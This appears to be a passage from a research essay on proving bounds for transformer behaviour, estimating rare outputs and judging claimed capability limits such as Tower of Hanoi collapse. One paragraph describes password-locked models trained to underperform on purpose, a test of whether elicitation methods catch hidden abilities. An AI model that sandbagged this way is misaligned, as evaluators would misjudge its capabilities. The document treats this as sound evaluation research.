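One reply is that it doesn't matter if several accounts fit, as long as the one in use lets researchers predict and control what the model does. Méloux and colleagues take this view seriously, and point out that classical mechanics has two formulations that describe the world differently but predict the same results.

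The comparison with mechanics works only if the accounts also agree about untested cases. The two formulations of mechanics agree on every experiment, but two circuits that match on 200 prompts may differ on the next one. A circuit is good enough for steering a model away from a known bad behaviour if it does so reliably. A claim that a model can't do something is harder to support, because the account may leave out a second pathway.

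Another reply is that researchers can rule out one method's mistakes by comparing it with methods that make different assumptions. They can also repeat a search and keep only the edges that most runs select, as Makou and colleagues recommend. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* compared methods on prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", where the next two digits should be greater than 11. In 2023, Hanna and colleagues had traced this ability in GPT-2 small to MLP neurons that raise the probability of years later than the starting year, whatever that year is.

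Goodfire's researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on the same model and found features that respond to larger numbers in a sequence, which fits the earlier account. But one of the most influential features favoured large numbers regardless of the starting year, so it would support 62 even after 90. Another was active only for starting years from 6 to 14. The transcoder may have split the neurons' work into narrower pieces, or it may do the comparison differently from the model. Goodfire also chose its features using a single prompt, while Hanna and colleagues combined many. A fairer comparison would choose both sets of parts from the same prompts, then ablate each set in the original model.

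## Turning an account of the internals into a bound

A guarantee is a proven bound on a model's behavior over a stated set of inputs, such as "this model is right on at least 95% of these 16.8 million inputs". Testing an account of the model on more prompts doesn't provide one, because it doesn't settle what the model does on the prompts left untested. When nobody can prove such a bound, a weaker alternative is to estimate the probability of an output too rare to appear in any sample of practical size.

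### Proving that a small transformer finds the largest number

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) give the clearest worked example so far in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random seed, to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. Each model has one layer with one attention head, no MLP, and about 8,300 parameters. There are only 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs, so a computer can run the model on all of them. This brute-force check is a proof of each model's exact accuracy, which averages 99.92%. But adding a fifth number to the input would make the proof at least 64 times longer.

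The weights show how the models do the task. The head's attention to a number grows by a factor of about 3.4 each time the number increases by 1, and the head copies whatever it attends to. On the input 50, 49, 49, 49, it puts 53.4% of its attention on the 50 and 46.6% on the three 49s. Copying a number raises its logit about 21.7 above the others, so the logit for 50 is higher than the logit for 49 by roughly (0.534 − 0.466) × 21.7 = 1.5.

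This structure allows a much shorter proof. Take the input 50, 12, 37, 20. For any wrong answer, the model's margin, multiplied by the softmax denominator, is a sum with one term per token: m for the largest number, q for the last one, and a(12) and a(37) for the other two. Then

m + q + a(12) + a(37) = ½[m + q + 2a(12)] + ½[m + q + 2a(37)].

The two brackets are the sums for the inputs 50, 12, 12, 20 and 50, 37, 37, 20. If the model gets both right, it must also get the original input right. Position has a small effect, so the proof assumes the worst order. The proof therefore needs to check at most 64³ = 262,144 combinations of largest, last and third number, each with a few variants. Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof.

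Their other 100 strategies avoid checking every combination of three numbers. They bound parts of the calculation separately and add up the worst cases, even if those cases can't occur together. Suppose one part contributes 5 when the largest number is odd and 1 when it is even, and another part does the reverse. The total is always 6, but adding the two minimums gives only 2. Moving the predictable portion of one part into the other before bounding them recovers much of this loss.

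| Proof | Operations | Accuracy proved, average of 151 models |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ (34 million) | 95.31% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ (2 million) | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without the rearrangement | 2²¹ | 34.9% |
| Sub-cubic, with a crude bound on the last token's direct effect | 2²¹ | 0.0003% |

The last row covers the last token's effect on the output that bypasses attention. Its contributions are typically about 2.5, which hardly matters on most inputs but could overturn a margin of 1.5. A proof that assumes the worst case for this path can't certify the model's answer on the input 50, 49, 49, 49, even if that answer is correct.

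The cubic proof leaves about 790,000 inputs unresolved, and the model is right on most of them. Sampling would estimate the accuracy better, since 10,000 random inputs give an estimate within about 0.1 percentage points. A proof is mainly useful when rare failures matter, but a loose bound doesn't rule them out.

The bounds can also be used to grade explanations. Among proofs of the same length, the bound tended to be tighter for models that more closely fitted the simplified description of attention. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) uses bounds this way on networks that learned operations such as combining permutations. For a substantial fraction of these networks, the proved accuracy was close to the true accuracy. This is stronger evidence for an explanation than a circuit passing tests that many other circuits also pass.

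The same approach can prove a limit if the score counts wrong answers instead of right ones. *Provably Overwhelming Transformer Models with Designed Inputs* (Stambler, Nezhadi and Coudron, 2025) proves a different kind of limit on a specific trained model. Its algorithm takes a transformer and a fixed text, and tries to prove that nothing added after that text, up to a chosen length, can change the output. The paper tests the algorithm on a single-layer transformer.

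### Why small unexplained errors compound

Gross and colleagues found that one simple pattern, in which larger numbers get more attention, accounts for nearly all of the head's attention scores. It is about 600 times as strong as the next pattern. Replacing the full table of scores with this pattern causes little error. But the table is a product of several matrices, and when they simplified each matrix separately, the bound on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the accuracy they could prove was trivial.

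The real errors mostly cancel out, but a proof must also cover the case where they all have the same sign, unless someone can show that this doesn't happen. For example, 100 errors of 0.1 with random signs usually add up to about 1, but could add up to 10. If the right answer leads by 3, the model will nearly always be right, but the worst-case proof will still fail. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors cancel.

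Depth makes this worse. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) uses the rule

error after a layer ≤ K × error before it + new error,

where K is the most that the layer can magnify a difference. If K is 2 and each layer adds 0.01, the bound is 0.15 after four layers, 41 after 12 and about 168,000 after 24.

That paper also gives a general recipe for turning a crosscoder into a proof, to try to avoid writing a new proof by hand for every model. A crosscoder is a kind of sparse autoencoder that uses one set of entries to rebuild the activations of many layers at once. In a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the recipe gives informative bounds for single MLP layers, but the error terms for the whole model are so large that its bound is uninformative.

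### Certifying a stand-in under rewording

Researchers who read features from a sparse autoencoder or transcoder need to know whether it still matches the model on inputs they haven't tried. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested this on five open-weight model families. They took sentences containing an ambiguous word and reworded the text before it by replacing one word with a synonym, replacing every content word, or having a language model rewrite the sentence. They recorded the activations at the ambiguous word and drew a box around them, with a lowest and highest value for each coordinate. Then they searched the box for the point that changed the 20 leading features the most.

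The table shows the overlap between the old and new top 20 features for sparse autoencoders, averaged over layers. The overlap is the number of shared features divided by the number that appear in either list, so 0.78 means that about 18 of the 20 stay in the list and 0.13 means that about five do.

| Model | One synonym | All synonyms | Full rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
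| Gemma 2 2B | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

These figures overstate what rewording alone does, because a point inside the box may not correspond to any real sentence. In the paper's main example, a request to culture a sample, four biological features drop out of the top eight. Ladner and Althoff present this as the effect of a synonym swap such as "somebody" for "someone", but they found the activation that causes it by searching the box and don't show that the reworded sentence produces that activation.

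A search can find a bad case but can't rule out a worse one. To bound the worst case, Ladner and Althoff used reachability analysis, which pushes the entire box through the network and computes a region certain to contain every possible result. The method works best when it tracks the model and the stand-in together. Suppose an input x lies between 1 and 3, the model computes 2x and the stand-in computes 1.9x. Bounding each separately gives 2 to 6 and 1.9 to 5.7, so the gap could seem as large as 4.1. Tracking them together takes into account that both depend on the same x, so the gap is 0.1x, which is at most 0.3.

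They found a substantial gap in every layer of GPT-2, and it grew in later layers. They then retrained the sparse autoencoder for layer 6 with a penalty on the size of the certified region, which cut the certified gap by about 90%. However, only two or three of the top 20 features were guaranteed to remain in the top 20 across the box.

Ladner and Althoff attribute this instability to the model itself, which changed its predicted next token on 21% of the rewordings that replaced one word with a synonym. A faithful stand-in should change its features when the model changes its computation, so this probably explains part of the instability. The retrained autoencoder also has only about 14 active features on a typical sentence, so some of its "top 20" weren't active.

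The 90% figure also needs context, because the median certified gap after retraining was still about 50 in the worst coordinate, although half of the boxes extended less than 0.7 from their centre. For changes of at most 0.01, retraining raised the median certified gap from 11 to 30. The retrained autoencoder is more stable, but it is less accurate on the original sentence.

These certificates cover one layer at a time. Certifying the whole model would require each layer's output region to fit inside the next layer's box, and at layer 6 of GPT-2 the box is about five times too small. A rewording that nobody recorded could also produce an activation outside the box, where the certificate doesn't apply. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar method to attention, for example to certify that the most attended positions stay the same throughout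 a small region around one input.

### Estimating a one-in-a-billion output

Suppose a model gives a dangerous output on one input in a billion. A service that handled a billion such inputs a day would produce that output about once a day. In 65,536 random tests, the chance of seeing it is about 0.007%, so a tester would almost certainly count zero, as they would if the true rate were one in 10²⁰. A count of zero shows only, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about one in 22,000. Measuring the real rate to within about 10% would take around 100 billion tests.

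In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) looked for ways to get better estimates from those 65,536 runs. They used transformers with one, two and four layers, and random inputs such as strings of hexadecimal characters or Python code. The rare event was a particular token being the model's top prediction. To have accurate probabilities to compare against, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs and chose tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion.

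One approach, importance sampling, makes the event more common in testing and then gives each occurrence less weight to compensate. Suppose the event occurs only when three particular tokens appear together, each with a probability of 1/1,000. If the tester instead draws each token half the time, the event occurs in one test out of eight. Each occurrence is then weighted by (0.001/0.5)³ = 8 × 10⁻⁹, so the average over all tests is 10⁻⁹, the event's true probability.

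This works only if the search can find inputs that trigger the output. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. Nobody knows a practical way to find an input that hashes to a chosen 256-bit value, but treating the hash as random gives that value a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶.

Their alternative, which doesn't require a trigger, splits each final activation into two uncorrelated parts, then combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real activations into about 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these that produce the target token. The method assumes that the two parts are independent, which is stronger than being uncorrelated. Both approaches did better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best.

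But importance sampling often gave an estimate of exactly zero, which Wu and Hilton's scoring rule couldn't handle. Before scoring, they adjusted each method's estimates using a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which someone auditing a real model wouldn't know. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison on the same models with a score that accepts zeros. The recombination method never gave an estimate of zero, but its estimates were too high, especially for the rarest tokens.

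They also propose a method that breaks a rare event into likelier steps. A one-in-a-billion event, for example, can be split into nine steps that each have a one-in-ten chance. The method starts with a set of activations, keeps those closest to producing the target token, makes varied copies of them and repeats until the activations produce the token. It was less biased than recombination, but its errors varied more from token to token. It also depends on a fitted description of which activations are normal, and flaws in that description caused some serious underestimates. When missing a danger is much worse than raising a false alarm, recombination can be the better choice because it tends to overestimate the probability.

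All of these experiments concern a single token. Parulekar and Liu also describe two recent approaches to whole responses, neither of which provides a guarantee. Angell and colleagues (2026) steer a model towards harmful answers to a fixed prompt, then use importance sampling to estimate how often the unsteered model would give them. Jones and colleagues (2025) forecast the risk at deployment scale from smaller tests.

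### Estimating from the weights alone

The methods above still run the model on samples. Wu and Hilton's colleagues at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) want to calculate such probabilities from the weights without running the model. For a single neuron this is easy. If two independent inputs follow the standard normal distribution and have weights 3 and 4, their weighted sum has a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²) = 5, and the average output after ReLU is 5/√(2π), or about 1.99.

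In later layers, the activations no longer follow a bell curve exactly. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) therefore carry averages, correlations and higher-order corrections from layer to layer. They tested this on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons and random weights. Using about as much computation as 5,695 samples, they estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a typical error below 30%, while sampling with the same computation does worse than guessing that the probability is zero.

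The method relies on random weights. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that training can make particular higher-order corrections important, so the algorithm would need some kind of advice, updated throughout training, about which ones to track. ARC's *Competing with sampling* sets the general goal of matching or beating sampling, given a suitable explanation of the network.

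The goal is still far off for trained networks. ARC's *AlgZoo* (January 2026) is a collection of tiny models, including some that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. For one of these, with ten parameters, a short calculation from the weights gives an error rate of about one in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. ARC more or less understands a 32-parameter model for lists of three, but not a 432-parameter model for lists of ten. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough if estimates from the weights merely matched sampling for most of the larger models in the collection, including the 432-parameter one.

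### Where the methods stop

| Method | Where it works | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of accuracy over all inputs (Gross and colleagues) | One-layer transformers with about 8,300 parameters | Not shown for several layers |
| Proof built from a crosscoder (*Interactions between crosscoder features*) | Single MLP layers of a 33-million-parameter model | That model as a whole |
| Certified gap between stand-in and model (Ladner and Althoff) | Single layers of models with up to 2.6 billion parameters | GPT-2 as a whole (124 million) |
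| Rare outputs estimated from sampled activations (Parulekar and Liu) | Transformers with up to four layers | Outputs longer than one token |
| Estimates from weights alone (Wu and colleagues; ARC) | Wide random networks, and trained ones with up to 32 parameters | A trained network with 432 parameters |

AI-written proofs have so far shown little sign of moving these limits. Ladner and Althoff used AI tools to write machine-checked proofs that the steps they added to an existing verifier are sound. These proofs make a mistake in the method less likely, but they don't shrink the certified gaps. AI could also devise a separate proof for each model, as Gross and colleagues did by hand. But the crosscoder recipe already automates that work in principle, and its bound for a 33-million-parameter model was still empty. An AI system would have to find out why the errors in a trained network cancel,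 and there may be no short explanation.

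## Deciding whether a claimed capability limit holds

Proofs that cover every input exist only for networks far smaller than frontier models. For a frontier model, we have to judge a claim such as "it can't plan" from tests the model has failed, partial evidence about its internals, and theorems about idealised transformers.

### Six steps, using the Tower of Hanoi

Suppose someone claims that language models can't solve the Tower of Hanoi with more than eight disks. This puzzle has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player moves the stack to another peg one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 255 for eight disks and 1,048,575 for 20.

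1. Fix the system. It could be a single forward pass, a model that may write a stated number of tokens, a model with tools, or many copies of a model working together.
2. Fix the input sizes and the standard of success, such as a fully correct list of moves for nine disks in at least half of 25 attempts.
3. Identify the kind of evidence. It might be a theorem, a failed training run, a set of wrong answers or a measurement of activations.
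4. Try to elicit the ability with other wordings, solved examples, more room for written steps, and fine-tuning.
5. Locate the cause by changing one thing at a time. If a new wording fixes the problem, the cause was the prompt. If the same architecture succeeds after different training, the cause was the training or the data.
6. Narrow the claim until the evidence supports all of it.

The first step matters most here. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025, *The Illusion of Thinking*) had reasoning models list every move in one response. Critics then changed the system. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*) asked for a few moves at a time, and Lawsen (2025, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*) asked for a program that prints the moves. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*)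 built the largest system, which used separate model calls for each move and took a vote.

| System | Result |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, every move in one response (Shojaee and colleagues) | 18.2% correct with 8 disks, close to zero with 9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, a few moves per prompt (Dellibarda Varela and colleagues) | Breaks down at around 8 disks |
| Four models, writing a program (Lawsen) | Very high accuracy with 15 disks, in a small number of trials |
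| Small models, one move per call, with voting (Meyerson and colleagues) | 20 disks without an error |

These results don't conflict, but the original claim is false unless it specifies the first or second system.

### What successes and failures prove

If a system solves a puzzle by listing a million legal moves in the right order, that one list proves it can solve the puzzle at that size, because the list is too long to get right by luck. One right answer to a yes-or-no question proves almost nothing, since it could be a guess. A failure shows only that the system failed on that attempt. To establish a limit, a researcher needs either a complete check of a finite set of inputs, which covers only the prompt and settings used, or a theorem whose assumptions fit the system.

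A theorem about a capability limit applies only to models that meet its assumptions. Many popular arguments fail this condition, such as those that apply a theorem about a single forward pass to a model that writes out intermediate steps before answering. Even a theorem that does apply may not explain an observed failure, as when small transformers failed to learn PARITY (whether a string has an odd number of 1s) on eight-bit inputs.

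Low benchmark scores are even weaker evidence of a capability limit. Yuan and colleagues cite GPT-5.2 Pro's 29.2% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, as a reflection of how hard combinatorial problems are for these models. But the score describes one model at one time, and none of the theorems in their survey predicts it.

| Tool | What it can certify | What it leaves open |
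|---|---|---|
| Upper bound on an idealised transformer | No weights do the task at every length, if the assumptions fit | Where failures begin |
| Explicit construction | Some weights do the task | Whether training finds them |
| Training or fine-tuning run | The architecture can learn the task, if the run succeeds | Whether other training would work, if it fails |
| Output test | The system can solve the inputs it solved | Other inputs and prompts |
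| Probe or lens | A simple method can extract a quantity | Whether the model uses it |
| Patching or ablation | An activation affects the output on the tested prompts | Whether another pathway can do the same job |
| Circuit or attribution graph | A mechanism accounts for the tested behaviour | Whether it is the only one |
| Proof from the weights | A bound over a stated set of inputs | So far, anything close to the size of a language model |

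Only the first and last tools can prove an inability over inputs that nobody has tested.

### Facts that a model ranks correctly but almost never states

Output tests can also miss information that a model has stored. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measured how often this happens in versions of Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2 with seven to nine billion parameters. They asked the models roughly 1,700 questions about a person's spouse, a product's manufacturer, a performer's record label or a book's author.

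For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from the model and had another language model mark them. They added the correct answer by hand if it wasn't among them. They then compared several ways of scoring the answers, using

K = (correct–incorrect pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all such pairs).

If K is 1, every correct answer scores above every incorrect one, which they call perfect knowledge.

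The three external scores use only the model's output probabilities. The first is the probability of generating the answer, the second adjusts this for length, and the third is the probability of "True" when the model is asked whether the answer is correct. The internal score comes from a linear probe, which predicts whether a proposed answer is correct from the model's activations after it has processed the question and that answer. Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on other facts, mostly ones the model answered correctly.

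One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. Gemma's scores were:

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of generating it | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | About 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | About 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
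| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | About 0 | About 0 | 0.002 |
| K | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The probe did better than every external score for all three models and all four kinds of fact. On average, K was 40% higher with the probe than with the best external score, a relative difference like that between 0.5 and 0.7. The difference ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

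For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. Yet for 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it. This falls to 7.2% when counting only cases where the model also gave the correct answer a probability below 1%.

These results are better evidence about the model than most probing results because the words "Volvo B58", unlike the digits of a multiplication problem, don't determine the answer. The information must come from the model's weights or the probe's training, and Gekhman and colleagues took care to keep the test facts out of the probe's training data.

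But the probe shows recognition rather than recall, because someone has to supply the correct answer before the probe can rank it. The 9% should also be compared with chance. It is about one in six of the questions where every sample was wrong, and a random ranking would put the correct answer first that often if there were only five wrong answers. A thousand samples of an author's name will usually contain many more than five wrong names, so luck probably doesn't explain the result. A useful control would add a wrong answer that the model also never produced, then check how often the probe ranks it first.

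The probe helped less as a practical method. The models' usual answers were right 21.2% of the time, and choosing the answer the probe scored highest among the 1,000 samples raised this to 23.7%. It would have been 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among the candidates. So a model can contain a fact and still not state it in 1,000 attempts.

### Fine-tuning as a test of elicitation

When prompts fail, a researcher can fine-tune the model on solved examples. Suppose 50 examples raise its accuracy on new problems from 5% to 90%. The model probably had most of the ability already, because 50 examples are rarely enough to teach a skill from scratch. Training a copy with random weights on the same 50 examples would test this. If the improvement takes half a million examples, the fine-tuning may have taught the skill instead of revealing it.

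Failed fine-tuning is much harder to interpret than successful fine-tuning. Bai and colleagues' small transformer failed at four-digit multiplication until they also trained it to predict the running sum. Anyone who had tried only standard training would have reported that the model couldn't learn the task, when it needed an additional training objective.

A failed attempt to elicit a capability shows only what similar effort would achieve. A week's work by two evaluators is weak evidence about what a well-funded group could do in a year. Sampling results are limited too. If a model gives no right answer in 1,000 samples, we can be 95% confident that its success rate is below about 0.3%, but only for that prompt and those settings. Researchers should therefore report how many prompts and training examples they used, how much compute and time they spent, and what access they had to the model.

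Researchers can also test their usual methods on a model known to have the ability. They train the model to fail unless the prompt contains a password, then check whether the methods recover the ability without it. If the methods fail this test, their failure on the real target is very weak evidence that the target lacks the ability. Methods that pass might still miss an ability that is inaccessible for some other reason.

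Some researchers claim that no amount of effort could overcome a limit. In the doctoral thesis *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo (2026) claims to prove that accuracy has a ceiling past a critical reasoning depth, set only by the model's number of layers and width. Guo measured this depth at between 19 and 31 steps across 12 architectures, and fine-tuning on reasoning of the ideal length recovered less than four percentage points of accuracy. This result is useful evidence about that kind of fine-tuning, but the general claim is harder to accept because theorists have built fixed-size transformers that write out correct computations far longer than 31 steps. Any such ceiling must rest on assumptions that exclude those constructions.

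### Reasoning collapse on puzzles

Shojaee and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models on four puzzles, with 25 attempts at each puzzle size. Accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a size that varied with the model and the puzzle. Near that size, the models began to write less reasoning, although most had plenty of their token budget left. For one of the puzzles, the Tower of Hanoi, including the solution method in the prompt made no difference.

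The paper suggests that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". Some readers drew stronger conclusions. *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, presents the results as more evidence that these models don't reason reliably outside familiar cases.

Lawsen's strongest objection is that Shojaee and colleagues marked models wrong for failing to solve River Crossing puzzles that have no solution. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there. This is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed those cases, and reply that most models already failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

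Lawsen also argued that models stop early to avoid very long answers, and some do write that the pattern continues and leave out the rest. But by Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move, a 64,000-token limit leaves room for 12 disks, and the models failed with far fewer. Shojaee and colleagues add that with eight disks the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255, which a decision to stop early can't explain.

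By writing a program, the models show that they can produce the right algorithm. But that algorithm appears in many textbooks, and writing it down is a different task from carrying it out.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues' replication supports one side on the Tower of Hanoi and the other on River Crossing. On the Tower of Hanoi, Gemini 2.5 Pro still failed at around eight disks when it had to give only a few moves at a time. Two copies taking turns did worse, struggling from four disks onwards and often looping endlessly through legal moves. On River Crossing, the same model reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which is long but easy because one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others across. It had much more trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three.

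The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of difficulty. A sharp drop in accuracy also doesn't require a sharp limit on reasoning, because a small, constant error rate per move can produce one. If DeepSeek-R1's errors were independent and equally likely at every move, its 18.2% accuracy with eight disks would imply 99.3% accuracy per move. The same accuracy per move would give 43% with seven disks, 3% with nine and 0.1% with ten.

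That explanation is too simple for some of the results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got more than 100 moves right with 10 disks but made a mistake before move 50 with 12 disks. DeepSeek-R1 also failed with 8 disks when it always chose the most likely token, so random choices between tokens weren't the main cause.

*LEAD* (2026) distinguishes choosing the wrong move from losing track of the disks by giving the model the best strategy and asking it for the resulting position after every move.

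Meyerson and colleagues instead corrected the errors. For each move, their system keeps sampling answers until one is k votes ahead of all the others. If each vote is right with probability p, and all the wrong votes agree, the right answer wins with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

A single model that gets each move right 99% of the time would have essentially no chance of getting all 1,048,575 moves right. Requiring the chosen answer for each move to lead by three votes raises the chance to 34%, and requiring a lead of four raises it to 99%. The system also discards answers that are too long or badly formatted, because these tend to go with other mistakes. According to Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), a lead of three was enough for the 20-disk run, and small models without special reasoning training gave the best reliability for the money.

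Voting fails if the model makes the same mistake most of the time. Meyerson and colleagues also supplied the strategy and divided the task into single moves, so their result shows that models can carry out a very long plan, but not that they can find one.

The evidence supports only the claim that particular 2025 models failed when they had to list every move without tools. It doesn't show that the architecture caused the failure. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the approach to nine puzzles, but it also tests 2025 releases such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Kimi K2. These studies don't test the leading models of late 2026.

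### Tasks that need more operations than one forward pass

In *Hallucination Stations*, Sikka and Sikka (2025) make the much broader claim that a language model, or an agent built on one, can't correctly do a task that needs more operations than the model's forward pass performs. A forward pass over N tokens takes about N²d operations, where d is the model's width, regardless of the tokens' content. For example, Llama 3.2 3B used about 109 billion operations on every 17-token prompt they tried. Their theorem covers any task whose number of operations grows at least as fast as n³, where n is smaller than N.

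The first problem is that models write more than one token. With enough written steps, transformers can solve every problem in P, including the cubic tasks in the theorem.

Sikka and Sikka gave two replies to this objection. The first is that a single step may still be too complex for a single pass. But a program can divide any computation into very small steps, as the running-parity example did. The second reply, that real models can't write enough tokens for many tasks, is true. For example, listing every string of 40 bits would take over a trillion lines. But that limit comes from the length of the output, and it would stop any other program limited to the same output length.

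Their examples also don't fit the theorem. Multiplying two n × n matrices by the school method takes about n³ multiplications. But a prompt that writes out both matrices has at least 2n² tokens, so by their own formula a single pass takes at least 4n⁴d operations, which is more than n³.

Another example is checking that a route through 20 cities is the shortest. Sikka and Sikka say this requires comparing about 10¹⁷ routes, but an exact method from 1962 needs about 400 million steps. That is far fewer than the 109 billion operations Llama performs on a short sentence. However, this total is little evidence of whether Llama can do the check in one pass, because most of the operations happen in parallel and the weights determine what they compute.

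The proof relies on the time hierarchy theorem, which shows that some problems need more time than others. The theorem doesn't show that a particular problem needs more time just because the best known algorithm for it is slow. The argument therefore shows only that a model can't compute an answer that needs more operations than the model performs in producing its whole response. Sikka and Sikka also accept that several models working together can do more than one model can.

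### Theorems that hallucination is unavoidable

Other authors claim to have proved that language models must hallucinate (give false or made-up answers). The basic proof is a diagonal argument. It numbers all possible models and all possible questions, then defines the correct answer to question 1 as something model 1 does not output, the correct answer to question 2 as something model 2 does not output, and so on. Every model is then wrong about at least one question. A related proof uses the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever stops. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) points out that this second proof is essentially a diagonal argument too.

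The reasoning is valid, but it has little to do with the errors people complain about. Invented references and wrong author birthdays, for example, don't result from the halting problem. *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024) acknowledges that its theorem doesn't account for hallucinations on problems a model can solve.

The theorem also doesn't establish how often errors occur. Suppose question 1 makes up half of all questions asked, question 2 a quarter, question 3 an eighth, and so on. A model that answers the first 20 correctly and all the rest incorrectly gets infinitely many different questions wrong, but it errs on fewer than one in a million of the questions asked.

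The most important gap in the diagonal argument is that it treats "I don't know" as a failure because it isn't the correct answer. A model that gives this reply to every question never states anything false. The theorem therefore shows that no model can answer every question correctly, which is weaker than showing that every model must make things up.

A useful model would have to abstain only when it is likely to be wrong. Gekhman and colleagues' probe suggests that activations contain some of the information needed to do this. However, the samples included a correct answer for 44.3% of questions, and the probe picked one for only 23.7%. The impossibility theorems don't settle whether developers can train models to abstain reliably, which has to be tested empirically.

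### What 10,000 agents can do that one pass can't

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to one of the best-known open problems in mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem was whether a smooth flow can develop infinite speed in a finite time. The proof shows that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the group that found the solution had about 10,000 agents running at once and reached it 88 hours after the first agents started. The agents could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send each other messages. They wrote about 130 billion tokens on this problem. Another model then took 17 hours to turn the proof into a form that the proof checker Lean could verify.

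If 10,000 agents split 130 billion tokens evenly, each gets about 13 million. With 100 layers per pass, each agent could run up to 1.3 billion layers in sequence. A theorem about what fits into one forward pass doesn't limit this longer computation, in which agents could also store results outside their context, hand them to other agents and discard failed attempts.

Sikka and Sikka list simulating fluids with these equations among the tasks that require too much computation for a language model. A proof can answer a question about an enormous computation without running it, so the agents didn't have to simulate every possible flow. Lean, an ordinary program, checks each step of the proof, so they also didn't have to rely on another language model's opinion of it.

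People were part of the system too. OpenAI's staff gave different groups different versions of the problem, redirected agents when a related problem looked promising, and used another AI tool to pass the best ideas between groups. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, the approach also relied heavily on earlier work by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. A dispute over credit makes it harder to tell what else contributed to the result. Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on closely related problems using OpenAI's models among others, appeared to suggest that OpenAI had benefited from his work. OpenAI denies seeing that work, but can't rule out that anonymised data from his use of its models helped improve them.

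The result doesn't contradict the one-pass theorems, because each of the 130 billion tokens came from a forward pass with the same limits. It also doesn't show that one agent could have found the proof alone, or that the same model would always do a long multiplication correctly without tools.

Lean certifies the theorem but not the system that produced the proof. Mathematicians still have to check that the statement in Lean means what they intended, and one success isn't enough to estimate how often the system would succeed on other problems. OpenAI had also set agents to work on the other open Millennium Prize problems, then moved them to Navier–Stokes when that problem looked most promising. Their failure to solve the others before the move is therefore very weak evidence that the system couldn't have solved them.
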